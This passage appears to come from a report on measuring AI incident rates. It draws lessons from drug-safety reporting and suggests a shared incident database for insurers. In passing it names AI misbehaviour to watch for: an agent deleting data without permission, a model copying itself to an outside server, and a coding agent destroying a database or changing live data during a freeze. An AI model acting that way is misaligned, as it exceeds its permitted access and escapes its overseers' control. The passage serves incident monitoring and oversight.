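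The usage figures are also flawed. Newer models often process much more text to answer the same question, which looks like more use. Google's figures include AI that runs automatically with ordinary web searches. The company disclosures in the incident index mix completed harms with attempts the company blocked, and the number of disclosures rises when a company spends more on detection.

The measured trend depends heavily on which two sources are compared. AI Incident Database records relative to business spending fell by 91% between 2023 and 2025. In the only pair from a single provider, OpenAI's moderation actions relative to ChatGPT messages fell by 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. The periods differ, and better detection may have kept the second ratio from falling further, but its two numbers are more closely matched because both concern the same company's users.

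Trout and colleagues describe their result as "directional but not definitive", which seems fair. Mengesha's team also concludes that harm per use fell, but this is not independent confirmation, because both studies relied partly on OpenAI's figures and Sean McGregor worked on both.

Insurers would need a better measure to set prices, because the index mostly reflects consumer use and they mainly want to know about businesses that deploy AI agents. They could divide the claims from a group of insured companies by those companies' AI use. That would remove the mismatch between the two indices, though not every loss leads to a claim. The report recommends that insurers build a shared database of incidents from public sources and their own customers, which could supply the numerator.

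### What imperfect records can still support

A database can supply a lower bound on how often a harm occurs. If ten records describe confirmed injuries to ten different people, at least ten people were injured. Unreported cases don't make this minimum wrong, but duplicates and invented reports can, so each record needs checking. The true number may be far higher, as it is for harmful chatbot conversations.

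Incomplete and partly duplicated reports can also give early warnings. In its study *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), the European Medicines Agency applied the proportional reporting ratio to old data to see whether it could have found drug problems sooner. The ratio would have detected about 54% of the clinically important problems earlier than routine methods did, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance Signal Detection Methods Help Detect Drug Safety Issues Earlier* (2010). This is direct evidence that such reports can be useful, although the agency was testing its own system and looking back at problems already known.

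Regulators review some events without waiting for a statistical signal. The European Medicines Agency recommends a list of designated medical events, mostly conditions that are usually caused by a medicine. Staff review every report of these events, even if there is only one. A similar list for AI could include an agent that deletes data without permission or a model that copies itself to an outside server. These events have few explanations besides the AI system, so a single credible report would justify an investigation.

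De considers FAERS especially good for detecting harms that are otherwise rare and those that appear soon after a person takes the drug, but less useful for common conditions. By the same reasoning, AI incident databases should be better at revealing that a coding agent suddenly destroyed a database than that a hiring program is biased. Employers discriminated long before they used AI, so one more biased decision would not look unusual.

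An engineer who wants to prevent an incident from recurring may not need a count. One well-documented case can show that an agent had permission to change live data during a freeze, and a company can remove that permission the same day. Duplicate records of the incident would not change the repair.
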